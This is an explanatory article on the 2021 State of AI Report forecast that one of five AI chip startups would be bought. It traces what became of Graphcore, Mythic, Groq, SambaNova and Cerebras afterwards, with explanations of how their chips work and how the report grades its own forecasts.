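# The 2021 forecast that an AI chip startup would be bought: Graphcore, Cerebras, SambaNova, Groq and Mythic since then

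## The 2021 forecast and the five companies it named

The State of AI Report is an annual review of artificial intelligence research, business and policy that the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth began in 2018. Each edition ends with a short list of forecasts for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. In October 2021, Benaich and Hogarth predicted that a large technology company or an established chipmaker would buy at least one of five startups: Graphcore, Cerebras, SambaNova, Groq and Mythic. All five made AI accelerators, which are chips built mainly to run the arithmetic of neural networks. Nobody bought any of the five within the year, and Benaich and Hogarth marked the forecast a miss.

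All five companies hoped to take customers from Nvidia, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) handle most AI computing. Since the 2021 forecast, SoftBank has bought Graphcore, Mythic has run short of money and recovered, Nvidia has licensed Groq's technology, Intel has tried and failed to buy SambaNova, and Cerebras has listed on the stock market.

### The wording and the verdict

*State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2021) predicted a "wave of consolidation in AI semiconductors". It named the five startups and expected to see one or more of them "acquired", with "a large technology company or major semiconductor incumbent" as the buyer. This was the fourth of eight predictions, listed under a heading that gave the period as the next 12 months. The report came out on 12 October 2021, so the window ran to October 2022.

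The purchase of a sixth startup would therefore not have fulfilled the forecast, and neither would the sale of Graphcore to a private equity fund. On a plain reading of "acquired", a minority investment or a technology licence would not have counted either. The "wave" is vague because the authors did not specify how many deals would make one. Kahn (2021), in *What's big in A.I. this year*, a Fortune article based on a conversation with both authors, left out the wave and reported only that one of the five would find a buyer.

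On 11 October 2022, *State of AI Report* (Benaich, Hogarth and colleagues, 2022) graded the forecast "No", explaining that "No new announced AI semiconductor consolidation has happened yet." One could quibble with that explanation, because AMD, a rival of both Intel and Nvidia, bought Pensando in 2022 (TechInsights, *Year in Review*). But that deal did not fulfil the forecast, since Pensando made data processing units, which handle networking and storage tasks in a data centre, and was not one of the five companies named.

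### How the chips work

For a computer, a neural network is mostly a long series of multiplications. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a large table of stored numbers (the model's parameters) and passes the result to the next layer. A general-purpose processor can do this, but slowly, because much of its silicon is for other jobs. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which also takes thousands of simple calculations in parallel, so the same hardware suits neural networks. They design AI accelerators specifically for neural networks, leaving out graphics hardware and using the space for multiplication and memory.

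Training sets a model's parameters from data. The computer runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to it, and adjusts every parameter slightly. It repeats this cycle many times, usually across many chips that have to exchange their adjustments. It must also store each layer's intermediate results until the backward pass needs them. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers, with the parameters fixed and no backward pass. A developer pays for a training run once, but the bill for inference grows with every question users ask.

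When a language model answers a question, inference has two stages. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once. All the prompt's tokens (words or fragments of words) are available together, so the chip can process them in parallel, and its speed at arithmetic sets the pace. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. For every new token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again and do only a little arithmetic with each. Memory speed then sets a ceiling for a single user:

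tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ total size of the parameters

A model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 20 gigabytes. Memory that delivers 2,000 gigabytes a second can supply all the parameters 100 times a second, so the user gets at most 100 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic units are. An operator can serve many users in one batch so that each read of the parameters is shared among them, which raises total output but does not make any one answer arrive sooner.

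So where the parameters are stored matters a great deal. SRAM is memory on the processor itself. It is very fast, but each bit needs several transistors, which take up expensive chip area, so processors have little of it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor. It is slower but holds far more. Graphcore's 2020 chip was very large, at 823 square millimetres, and had 900 megabytes of SRAM, according to AnandTech's *Graphcore Series E Funding*. The 20-gigabyte model above would need 23 of those chips to fit entirely in SRAM. A single 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100, the leading GPU of the time, could hold it in HBM.

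Software also makes it hard for customers to leave Nvidia. CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, includes large libraries of routines already tuned for them. Most AI researchers never write CUDA code. They work in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls the CUDA libraries underneath. Those libraries only serve Nvidia's hardware, so a competitor has to write its own version of every routine that a customer's model uses, and the customer then has to test everything again and often adjust it. Graphcore built a software platform called Poplar for this purpose. *Graphcore raises $222 million in Series E Funding Round* (Toon, 2020) listed full support for PyTorch among the company's latest achievements, about four years after the company began. By 2022, Nvidia had over 3 million developers on its platform, by the count of Benaich and colleagues. They are not bound to it by contract,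 but a customer who leaves has to pay engineers to redo work that already runs.

### The five companies in October 2021

Graphcore, based in Bristol, England, spun out of the chip company XMOS in 2016, according to Orrick (2020), the law firm that advised it. Its chips had a large amount of SRAM close to many small processing cores, so data seldom had to leave the chip. Graphcore sold the chips to data centres in server units. Toon, the chief executive, wrote that the company's first published benchmarks showed its systems "clearly dominating the latest GPU-based setups".

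Cerebras, based in Sunnyvale, California, made a single chip out of most of a silicon wafer, the disc that factories normally cut into many chips. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, attached one to its Lassen supercomputer. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that this chip was 57 times the size of a standard data centre graphics card and had more than 1.2 trillion transistors. According to Electronic Design's *Cerebras Systems Raises $250 Million in Funding for Colossal AI Chips* (2021), the company targeted both training and inference in data centres.

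Rodrigo Liang and the Stanford professors Kunle Olukotun and Chris Ré founded SambaNova in 2017. Its software reconfigures the chip to match how data flows through each model. The company sold complete systems of hardware and software, as well as a subscription for businesses and public bodies that did not want to run them themselves (SambaNova, 2021). It claimed to train some models six times faster than Nvidia's DGX A100 computer, which SiliconANGLE attributed partly to SambaNova's nearly 13 times larger memory.

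Jonathan Ross founded Groq in 2016. Its "tensor streaming processor" has one large core instead of the thousands of small ones in a GPU. Software plans the chip's work in advance, which is meant to keep delays very short. In 2021, Groq was offering the chip for training and scientific computing as well as inference (Groq, 2021).

Mythic was unlike the other four companies. It began in 2012 as Isocline Engine Corp, according to Clarke's *Mythic doubles down on analog AI with $70 million more*. Its chips compute with analog electrical signals inside the memory that stores the parameters, which saves the energy of moving data back and forth. SiliconANGLE's *Mythic, maker of energy-efficient analog chips for AI, raises $70M* (2021) described its market as devices at the edge of the network, outside the data centre. Mythic (2021) pitched the chips for inference only.

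The five companies differed greatly in size. Most of the figures below come from their own funding announcements. Groq's valuation comes from The Information, and the total for Cerebras was calculated by subtracting the $250 million it raised in November 2021, a month after the forecast (Cerebras, 2021).

| Company | Main market | Raised by October 2021 | Latest valuation at that date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
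| SambaNova | Data centres, by sale or subscription | over $1 billion | over $5 billion (April 2021) | SambaNova |
| Graphcore | Data centres | over $710 million | $2.77 billion (December 2020) | Toon |
| Cerebras | Data centres and laboratories | $470 million | $2.4 billion (November 2019) | Cerebras; Electronic Design |
| Groq | Data centres and scientific computing | $367 million | $1.1 billion (2021) | Groq; The Information |
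| Mythic | Devices outside the data centre | $165.2 million | not announced | Mythic |

### Why a purchase looked likely

Chipmakers had bought AI chip startups before. Intel acquired two designers of AI accelerators, Nervana in 2016 and Habana Labs in 2019. At the end of 2016, analysts cited by Fortune (2016) already expected more acquisitions. They thought AMD, and to a lesser extent the British chip designer Arm, might buy startups to catch up with Intel and Nvidia, and they named the chip startup Wave Computing as a possible target. Rob Toews, a venture investor who writes for Forbes, made nearly the same forecast as Benaich and Hogarth for the calendar year 2021, and it also failed.

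Several plausible buyers also already owned shares in the startups. Microsoft joined Graphcore's 2018 funding round as a new investor, and Dell's venture arm added to its existing stake (Orrick, 2018). Intel's venture arm and GV, formerly Google Ventures, held shares in SambaNova. Hewlett Packard Enterprise co-led Mythic's round in May 2021. Such shareholders usually see more of a startup's technology and finances than outsiders, which makes a bid easier to prepare. But a stake is weak evidence that a company intends to bid, because large technology companies hold small stakes in many startups they never buy.

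### Why no buyer came

The startups had little need to sell. Between the end of December 2020 and November 2021 all five raised new money, about $1.5 billion in total. Graphcore expected to hold over $440 million in cash when its round closed. Four weeks into the forecast window, investors valued Cerebras at more than $4 billion, nearly 70% above its previous valuation according to Bloomberg's *Artificial Intelligence Chip Startup Nabs $4 Billion Valuation* (2021). The companies planned to spend the money on competing. SambaNova announced that it would "aggressively challenge legacy competitors", and Ross said Groq would drive the cost of computing to zero. Companies making such statements in April were unlikely to sell by the following autumn unless something went wrong.

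Buyers had little evidence to justify the startups' high prices. In *Where's the AI Competition?*, an editorial for the chip analysts TechInsights, Gwennap put Nvidia's share of the data centre AI market at nearly 90% and judged that the well-funded startups had not shown any advantage over Nvidia's current chips, let alone the next generation. Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova were in production but had published few benchmarks or none, and Gwennap suspected a mixture of deficient hardware and unoptimised software. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia In The Hot Seat?* was more positive about Nvidia's rivals. It argued that as AI workloads diverged, some rival training chips, from a field that included Graphcore's and Habana's, were starting to find a niche, though a buyer's board would be hard to persuade to pay $3 billion or $5 billion for one.

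Some of the obvious buyers had chips of their own by then. Intel had Habana, which began shipping its second generation of training chips in 2022, and Google was on the fourth generation of its Tensor Processing Unit. Other large cloud companies had started in-house projects, which Gwennap considered expensive, and pointless where Nvidia sold something better. Nvidia could not easily have bought a startup. Its 2020 agreement to buy Arm for $40 billion collapsed in 2022 under opposition from regulators and competitors.

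Markets fell during the forecast window. Benaich and colleagues estimated that companies using AI would raise 36% less in 2022 than in 2021, with funding rounds above $100 million down by 55%. Over the same period, the combined value of listed companies in their sample dropped 29%, while that of private ones rose 16%. This gap probably made sales harder in the short run, even though a downturn might be expected to force some. A private company gets a new price only when it raises money or sells, so a startup still living on cash raised in 2021 could keep its old valuation on paper, and its owners would measure any offer against it. Buyers, meanwhile, were looking at share prices that had just fallen.

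Meanwhile Nvidia kept growing. In the 2022 edition, Benaich and colleagues put its data centre revenue at $10.6 billion for the year and $3.26 billion for the final quarter. They label the year 2021, but the figures match Nvidia's fiscal 2022, which ended in January 2022. At the final quarter's pace, the division would bring in about $13 billion a year. That is more than the combined $11.9 billion at which investors had most recently valued Nvidia's three most valuable challengers, SambaNova ($5.1 billion), Cerebras ($4 billion) and Graphcore ($2.8 billion). Comparing annual sales with company valuations gives a sense of scale, but it is little help in judging whether the valuations were fair. A direct comparison of revenues was impossible because the startups did not publish theirs.

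The same edition counted how often AI researchers mentioned using each company's chips in their papers. Nvidia's appeared 90 times as often as those of Graphcore, Habana, Cerebras, SambaNova and the Chinese company Cambricon combined. Graphcore's appeared most often among the challengers. Papers are a skewed sample, since academics use what their universities already own, and Benaich and Hogarth (2022) caution in *State of AI Report 2022* that the count does not measure chips shipped or revenue. The count does give some evidence of CUDA's influence, because the students who wrote those papers had learned to work with Nvidia's software.

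### How the authors grade themselves

Benaich and Hogarth's forecasts are unusual in that anyone can check them. According to an audit of the record, State of AI Report (2026), each forecast gets a hit, a partial or a miss in the next edition, with a one-line justification, and nobody edits the original wording afterwards. A partial means the forecast had the right direction but failed a specific condition. The authors grade the forecasts themselves and advise readers to treat the partials with suspicion.

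Through the 2026 edition, the publishers had graded 69 forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, a score of 48% counting only full hits or 57% with half credit for partials. The eight forecasts from 2021 produced four hits and four misses. Hardware is one of the weaker subjects, with three hits, one partial and four misses, or 44% with half credit for the partial. Forecasts about industry, meaning products and company behaviour, scored 75% across the 2018 to 2024 editions, but a miss from the 2025 edition lowered that to about 68%. The publishers blame misses on excessive precision about transactions, and their first example is the chip consolidation that never closed.

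With only eight hardware forecasts, changing one verdict moves the score by more than twelve percentage points, and two of the three forecasts graded correct are worth re-examining. One was the 2020 prediction that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of Arm. The forecasters graded it a success in October 2021, when the deal was delayed but not yet cancelled, and Kahn called them "half-right". The deal was cancelled a few months later, which proved the prediction correct.

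The other grade is harder to defend. The 2023 State of AI Report predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of inference chips. According to the scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), the 2024 edition broadened this to "acquires or builds", then graded it a hit based on cloud companies' in-house chips and reported fundraising by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. That change seems to conflict with the rule against editing. Counting the prediction as a miss lowers the hardware score to 31%.

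The scorecard also shows how the authors' expectations for chip startups changed after 2021. In October 2022 they predicted that a well-known startup would shut down or sell for less than half its last valuation within a year. That prediction also missed, because there were markdowns but no major closures or distressed sales. In 2024 they predicted that challengers would not meaningfully weaken Nvidia's position, and the scorecard lists that prediction as a hit.

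The publishers say their missed forecasts share a problem of "Timing, more than direction." They cite a 2018 forecast that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. That forecast missed its deadline but had come true by 2022. The 2021 chip forecast seems to fit the pattern, since SoftBank later bought Graphcore, but this explanation is generous for a forecast of this type. Venture investors eventually want their money back, and a startup can return it only through a sale or a stock market listing. Given enough time, at least one of five such companies is very likely to be sold, so most of the risk in Benaich and Hogarth's 2021 forecast came from its twelve-month limit.

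The 2022 edition carried a bonus page, titled "better late than never", that regraded several old misses as late successes. The current scorecard keeps the original grades, and the audit defends this by arguing that a forecast must be able to fail by its deadline. By that standard, the October 2022 verdict stands even though Graphcore was later bought.

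## Mythic and Graphcore run short of money, and what followed

The State of AI Report forecast in October 2022 that a high-profile chip startup would shut down or sell for less than half its "most recent valuation" within a year. That did not happen in time, but two of the five companies from the 2021 list came close to fulfilling the forecast. Mythic ran out of cash within a month of the forecast and survived on a small rescue round. Graphcore lasted longer, but in July 2024 it sold for roughly a fifth of its 2020 valuation.

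### How Mythic computes with electric current

Mythic's chips do their arithmetic inside flash memory. A flash cell is a transistor that traps electric charge and holds it even with the power off. The trapped charge determines the cell's conductance, or how easily current flows through it. Phones and memory cards use this effect to store bits. Mythic sets each cell's conductance to represent one parameter of a neural network.

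Applying a voltage to a cell then performs a multiplication, because the current that flows equals the voltage times the conductance. If many cells feed the same wire, their currents add up without any further circuitry. In the textbook version of the scheme, with the inputs as voltages V and the parameters as conductances G, the current on the wire is

I = V₁G₁ + V₂G₂ + … + VₙGₙ

This is the sum of products that a neural network layer needs, and a grid of cells with many output wires computes many such sums at once. According to WikiChip Fuse's *Analog AI Startup Mythic To Compute And Scale In Flash*, each tile of Mythic's chip can handle a table of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters within a few microseconds. The parameters stay in place, whereas a GPU has to fetch them from memory.

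The rest of the computer works with digital numbers, so the chip has to measure each output current and convert it to a digital value. Mythic's M1076 chip has 19,456 converters for this and stores 79.69 million parameters, or 4,096 per converter, according to IEEE's *Feed Your Mind*, the announcement of a talk about the chip. Converters take up space and use energy, so the design is worthwhile only when each conversion completes a long sum. A full 1,000-by-1,000 tile performs a million multiplications for 1,000 output conversions. A small layer that fills only a corner of the tile performs far fewer multiplications per conversion.

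Conversion also reduces precision. The M1076's converters are 8-bit, so they can output only 256 levels. The exact sum of a thousand products of 8-bit numbers could take about 26 bits, so the converter rounds most of the detail away. Neural networks often tolerate rounding. Electrical noise is a harder problem, because small disturbances don't change a digital circuit's answer as long as 0 and 1 remain distinguishable, while every disturbance in an analog circuit changes the answer a little. TechInsights' *Ambient Scientific* makes this point about another company's analog chip, and Moyer, in *Aspinity Tackles Analog Variability*, blames variations in manufacturing and in the chip's surroundings for trouble at several analog AI projects.

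The M1076 is also small for language models. A model with 10 billion parameters would need about 126 of the chips. One chip may be enough for a camera or drone that has to recognise objects on little power, and Mythic was pursuing that market in 2021.

### Mythic's crisis and recovery

Mythic was still sending out sample chips when it raised $70 million in May 2021. It had interest from the video surveillance, industrial, drone and headset markets, but had announced no customers and reported no sales revenue nine years after its founding, according to AIwire (2021).

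The money lasted about eighteen months. In *Mythic strapped for cash*, Manners (2022) quoted a LinkedIn post from that November by Ty Garibay, Mythic's head of engineering, who was looking for a new job. Garibay wrote that the company "ran out of runway with the investors before we could get to revenue". If Mythic had closed then, Benaich and his colleagues could have claimed a correct forecast within weeks, although readers might have disputed whether the smallest of the five companies was "high-profile".

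In March 2023 Mythic announced a $13 million round, less than a fifth of what it had raised in 2021. The money came from three existing investors and two new ones, including the firm of Hermann Hauser, a founder of Acorn Computers. Dave Fick, a co-founder, became chief executive and kept a smaller team to work on the core technology. Mythic (2023) reported that it was shipping the M1076 to the defence company Lockheed Martin and expected a successor to approach production in 2024. TechInsights, in *Encharge Recharges In-memory Compute*, described Mythic as "barely hanging on" and thought its job cuts had damaged the credibility of in-memory computing in general.

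Taner Ozcelik, who had founded Nvidia's automotive business, joined Mythic as chief executive in 2024. In December 2025 the company raised $125 million. DCVC, a venture capital firm that had backed Mythic since 2016, led the round, and the other investors included Honda and Lockheed Martin. Added to the $178 million Mythic reported in 2023, this makes a total of about $303 million. SiliconANGLE's *Compute-in-memory chip startup Mythic raises $125M round* (2025) put the total at just over $175 million, less than Mythic had reported before the round.

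Mythic (2025) claimed that its design performs 120 trillion operations per second per watt, 100 times the efficiency of the best GPUs. DCVC's *Mythic raises $125M to break through AI’s power wall* describes such figures as measured and validated in production chips, but DCVC is the lead investor. The 120 trillion figure also seems to leave out the energy that a working system needs for anything besides multiplication and addition. Mythic puts the energy of one multiplication and addition at 17 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule). Counting that as two operations, as chipmakers usually do, gives about 118 trillion operations per second per watt before including the chip's other work.

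It is also unclear which chip the number describes. Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026) links the same 120 trillion to Mythic's next generation, which will use flash cells from a Microchip subsidiary, and Mythic's *Accelerate AI Innovation Today* lists the next processor, the M2, for 2027. Mythic's boldest claim, based on internal benchmarks, is that its technology produces up to 750 times as many tokens per second per watt as Nvidia's best GPUs on language models with a trillion parameters. A model of that size would need more than 12,000 of the M1076, so the comparison presumably involves chips that customers cannot yet buy.

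Mythic then bought Videantis, a small German designer of digital processors, in January 2026, according to Mythic's website. *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, 2026), an interview with managers of both companies published in November, called the arrangement a partnership. But Videantis became a wholly owned subsidiary of Mythic, and all five Videantis founders joined Mythic, according to *Mythic acquires videantis*, a statement from eCAPITAL, a Videantis investor that remains a shareholder. Mythic paid in cash and shares, and the deal closed after German authorities approved the foreign investment. Taylor Wessing (2026), the law firm that advised Mythic, did not name a price.

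Ozcelik explained the purchase to Harold by saying that Mythic's analog hardware can only do matrix multiplication, which Ozcelik put at 95% of the problem, and something digital has to do the other 5%. That remainder matters for the energy claims. If it also takes 5% of the energy, cutting the energy used for multiplication 100-fold would leave 0.95 ÷ 100 + 0.05, or about 6% of the original energy, which is a 17-fold saving. To get near 100-fold, Mythic also has to make the digital part far more efficient.

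Videantis also had a widely used product, which Mythic lacked. Its managing director says its processor design runs rear-view cameras in more than 30 million cars. Cars are now central to Mythic's plans. Honda and Mythic have announced an agreement for Honda to license Mythic's analog technology and for the two to develop a chip for vehicles due in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so any large sales of the chip are still years away.

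### Graphcore's chip and the software it needed

Graphcore's intelligence processing unit (IPU) is a digital chip, but it is also designed to keep data close to the arithmetic. Its 900 megabytes of SRAM are divided among well over a thousand small cores, so each has less than a megabyte. A core reads its own memory very quickly but cannot directly read another core's. The chip therefore works in rounds. All the cores calculate with the data they hold, wait until the slowest has finished, and then exchange results before the next round.

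This arrangement leaves a lot for the software to do. On a GPU, the cores share a large pool of HBM, and the hardware fetches data when a program needs it. Graphcore's Poplar software has to set, before the program runs, which core stores each piece of the model, what each core calculates and when data moves between them. If it divides the work unevenly, most cores sit idle until a few busy ones finish. If a model outgrows the SRAM, Poplar has to spread it over several chips or load parts of it from slower memory off the chip. Graphcore sold its later Bow chips in machines of four, which SiliconANGLE (2024) rated at 1.4 quadrillion operations per second.

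A peak rate like that is a poor guide to how fast a chip trains a real model, which the industry measures with a shared set of tests called MLPerf. In the training tests, each company reports how long its system takes to bring a standard model to a fixed accuracy. Adding chips can shorten that time, so a comparison of chip designs has to allow for the number of chips and the power they draw. Around the time Nvidia introduced its Hopper chips in 2022, Gwennap judged that Graphcore's results fell well short of those from Nvidia's previous generation, Ampere, both per chip and in power efficiency.

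That fell far short of the dominance over GPUs that Toon had claimed in 2020, based on Graphcore's own benchmarks. However, Graphcore was the only one of the best-funded startups to submit official MLPerf results.

### Customers leave and the cash runs down

Graphcore's revenue fell 46% in 2022, from $5 million to $2.7 million, while its pre-tax loss grew 11% to $204.6 million, according to UKTN (2023). The company blamed the wider economy for "softer demand for hardware sales". The economy can be only part of the explanation, since Nvidia's data centre division had just sold more than $3 billion of products in a single quarter.

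The accounts also mention lower sales to "key strategic customers", quoted in Techzine's *After Arm adventure, SoftBank acquires British AI firm Graphcore*. Microsoft, which had invested in Graphcore in 2018, was probably one of them. Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024) reports that a "landmark deal" with Microsoft fell through in 2022. Former employees told Sifted that the company had made poor commercial and technical decisions while the AI market changed in ways that didn't suit it.

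The complaint of a smaller customer, the Dutch cloud company HyperAI, gives a better idea of what went wrong. Its head, Andrew Foe, had believed in 2021 that Graphcore could beat Nvidia. By Techzine's account, HyperAI could not get the technical support it needed, became an Nvidia partner instead, and sued Graphcore for breach of contract in March 2024. Graphcore's chip relied so heavily on its software that customers needed engineers to help them adapt their models, but the company was laying people off. It closed its operations in Norway, Japan and South Korea, and its headcount fell 21% to 494. US restrictions on sales of AI technology to China hurt it further in 2023, according to eeNews Europe's *Could SoftBank, OpenAI buy lossmaking Graphcore?*.

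Graphcore had expected to hold more than $440 million in cash when its last funding round closed at the end of 2020. Two years later it had $157 million in cash and short-term investments, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK’s Nvidia Rival, Graphcore, Needs Funds After Loss Widens* (2023). That would last about nine months at the 2022 rate of loss, though accounting losses are only a rough guide to cash spent. Graphcore warned of "material uncertainty" about its survival unless it found new money by May 2024, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Graphcore's losses grow, AI chip company seeks new funding to survive*.

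Graphcore filed those accounts on 4 October 2023, the same month in which Benaich and his colleagues graded their forecast of a distressed sale a miss. They were right that the deadline had passed without one, but Graphcore was already an obvious candidate. They were also right about the markdowns they cited, as Sifted reported that Graphcore's investors had written down their shares over the eighteen months before the company was sold.

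### The sale to SoftBank

Graphcore began looking for a buyer in February 2024. On 11 July it announced that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had bought the whole company. Toon (2024), in *Graphcore joins SoftBank Group to build next generation of AI compute*, called the deal "a great outcome for our company", and Vikas Parekh of SoftBank's investment arm said new chips were essential to reach artificial general intelligence. Toon told reporters that Graphcore had lacked scale, as its 500 people were competing against companies with tens of thousands doing the same work.

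The companies did not disclose the price. Bloomberg's unnamed sources put it at around $600 million, according to SiliconANGLE, and the Wall Street Journal reported a little more, according to Semafor's *SoftBank acquires UK chipmaker Graphcore as it pushes into AI* (2024). A Graphcore investor told Jon Peddie Research that the price was about £400 million ($517 million), according to its article *SoftBank buys Graphcore*. Toon denied reports of $500 million but gave no other figure.

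The uncertainty about the price hardly matters for the 2022 forecast, which required a sale for under half of Graphcore's valuation. The last funding round valued the company at $2.77 billion, and half of that is $1.385 billion, more than twice the prices reported in the press. A price of $600 million is about 22% of the valuation, and the lowest estimate is 19%. The sale therefore met the price condition, but about nine months after the forecast had expired.

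This calculation uses the valuation from the last funding round, which is the natural reading of "most recent valuation". Investors' own valuations were much lower by then. The investment trust Schroder British Opportunities reported that the sale brought in 22% more than its valuation of the stake in the first quarter of 2024, according to Alliance News' *Bristol-based AI chipmaker Graphcore bought by SoftBank*.

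Venture investors usually hold preference shares, which entitle them to recover their money before holders of ordinary shares receive anything. Sifted put the total invested in Graphcore at nearly $700 million (the company's own 2020 figure was over $710 million), and its sources said the company sold for less than that. This left nothing for ordinary shares, and Toon confirmed that employees with stock options or restricted stock would receive nothing from the deal. Toon himself would receive a payout. Jon Peddie Research reported that current staff would get new share arrangements to encourage them to stay, while former employees lost their options.

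Some investors did fairly well out of it. Chrysalis Investments expected about $56 million, which it attributed to its protected "position in the capital structure". Molten Ventures, which first invested in 2016, received $26 million.

### Did SoftBank count as a buyer under the 2021 forecast?

The forecast required "a large technology company or major semiconductor incumbent", and SoftBank does not fit neatly into either category. The case for counting it rests mainly on its control of Arm, a chip designer it bought for $32 billion in 2016. SoftBank kept a majority of the shares when Arm returned to the stock market in September 2023. It was also reportedly seeking $100 billion for an AI chip venture to compete with Nvidia, according to CRN's *SoftBank Acquires Chip Designer Graphcore On ‘Journey’ To Artificial General Intelligence*. On this reading, the purchase was ordinary consolidation,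 because SoftBank already controlled a major chip designer and bought another to build up its chip business.

However, SoftBank is in the news mostly as an investor, and the executive who spoke for it in the announcement was a managing partner at its fund management business. Arm, a listed company with other shareholders, was not the buyer, and its spokesperson had denied that it was in talks to acquire Graphcore, according to eeNews Europe. A strict grader could therefore say that an investment group had bought a struggling company cheaply, as a private equity fund might.

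The first reading seems more convincing, because SoftBank kept Graphcore running as a chip company and Toon, when asked about Arm, said he expected Graphcore to cooperate "across the SoftBank family". Either way, SoftBank bought the company 21 months after the forecast window closed.

### Graphcore since the sale

Graphcore kept its name, its Bristol headquarters and its offices in Cambridge, London, Gdansk and Hsinchu. Toon and his co-founder, Simon Knowles, stayed in their posts at the time of the sale, and Toon promised to expand the British workforce "significantly". Graphcore's stated task was to work on the next generation of AI computing, including new chips, systems and software.

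SoftBank has since put more money into Graphcore, which issued a single new share for $457 million on 10 April 2026. A spokesperson confirmed that SoftBank had paid for the share, according to Digital Today, which cited CNBC. The payment is about three-quarters of Graphcore's reported purchase price and more than twice its 2022 loss. A person familiar with both companies told CNBC to expect more payments during the year.

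Graphcore now has more British competition. Fractile, which is developing inference chips with memory directly above the processor, raised $720 million in November 2026 and was valued at about $7 billion, two and a half times Graphcore's peak valuation. Harold (2026), in *Europe's AI chip moment*, thinks Graphcore's advantage over such newcomers is its years of experience with chips, software and customers, including the setbacks.

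## Nvidia licenses Groq's design and Intel fails to buy SambaNova

Fractile's investors were paying for fast inference, and demand for it had already helped Groq and SambaNova. In 2021 both companies offered their chips for training as well as inference. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's inference technology in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. By July 2026 investors valued SambaNova at $11 billion, months after it had discussed a sale to Intel for about $1.6 billion.

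### Why fast answers became valuable

People read a chatbot's reply at fewer than ten tokens a second, so a chip that produces 50 is fast enough. But an AI agent plans, writes code, runs other programs and checks the results in a loop. This can take thousands of tokens, and the user has to wait for all of them, as Wheatley (2026) explains in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*. A task that needs 20,000 tokens takes about seven minutes at 48 tokens a second and 20 seconds at 1,000.

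Memory speed limits how fast a chip can produce tokens for a single user. If a model has 70 billion parameters at one byte each, the hardware has to read all 70 gigabytes for each token. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can produce at most 3,350 ÷ 70, or about 48, tokens a second. The table compares the H100 with two later Nvidia GPUs and Groq's first chip, using the manufacturers' peak memory speeds.

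| Chip | Memory holding the model | Terabytes read per second | Most tokens per second for one user | Chips needed to hold the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | HBM | 3.35 | 48 | 1 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | HBM | 8 | 114 | 1 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | HBM | 22 | 314 | 1 |
| Groq, first generation | SRAM | 80 | 1,143 | 305 |

Groq needs 305 chips because each has only 230 megabytes of SRAM. Its figure of 1,143 tokens a second assumes that the chips read their parts of the model one after another. Engineers can raise it by having several chips read at once, although passing results between chips reduces the gain. Eight H100 GPUs that each hold an eighth of the model could also read at once and reach about 380 tokens a second, so comparing single chips exaggerates Groq's advantage.

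Sharing each read among many users makes GPU tokens cheap. One H100 serving thirty people can produce about 1,400 tokens a second in total. Groq can share its reads too, but it has to pay for hundreds of chips before it can serve anyone, so its business depends on customers who will pay extra for speed.

### Groq's schedule and its cloud service

A GPU schedules many operations while it runs, such as which group of calculations goes next and which request reaches memory first. This flexibility helps with varied programs, but it can make the same step take a different amount of time on each run. Groq removed most of the hardware that does this scheduling. Its compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, sets in advance what every unit will do in each clock cycle. Numbers move across the chip past units for memory, multiplication and other arithmetic, and each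 unit picks up its inputs in the scheduled cycle.

Graphcore's software also planned the work ahead, but its cores had to stop after every round and wait for the slowest. On Groq's chips, each operation takes a predictable amount of time, so the compiler can leave out those waits. It can schedule traffic between chips in the same way, which lets hundreds of them work like one long assembly line. But engineers have to fit each new model to the hardware in advance, and a customer needs racks of chips to try even one large model.

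In 2024 Groq switched from selling hardware to selling access to its chips through GroqCloud, a service where developers send prompts over the internet and pay by the token. Groq could then adapt a popular model once and share the chips among many customers. Those customers didn't program the chips themselves, so they didn't have to replace any CUDA code. This avoided much of the software problem that had hurt Graphcore.

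By late 2025 Groq had raised about $3.3 billion and was valued at about $7 billion, according to The Decoder, up from $1.1 billion in 2021. Groq advertised its chips as up to ten times more energy-efficient than GPUs on language models.

### The deal of 24 December 2025

On Christmas Eve 2025, Groq announced that it had granted Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology. Jonathan Ross, Groq's founder and chief executive, and Sunny Madra, its president, would join Nvidia with other members of the team. Groq would remain an independent company run by Simon Edwards, until then its finance chief, and GroqCloud would continue.

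CNBC had just reported that Nvidia was buying Groq outright for $20 billion, but a source close to the matter told the news agency AFP that no sale had taken place, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia expands AI empire with Groq talent grab* (2025). The $20 billion figure came from Alex Davis, who heads one of Groq's investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025).

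Nvidia's annual report gives a lower amount of $17 billion, made up of $13 billion at closing and $4 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The two figures are compatible. Shareholders who later sued over the deal say that about $17 billion was the licence fee and the other $3 billion or so was Nvidia stock for some of Groq's executives and staff, according to a Korean news report, *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전…주주들 "수십억달러 손실"* (권, 2026).

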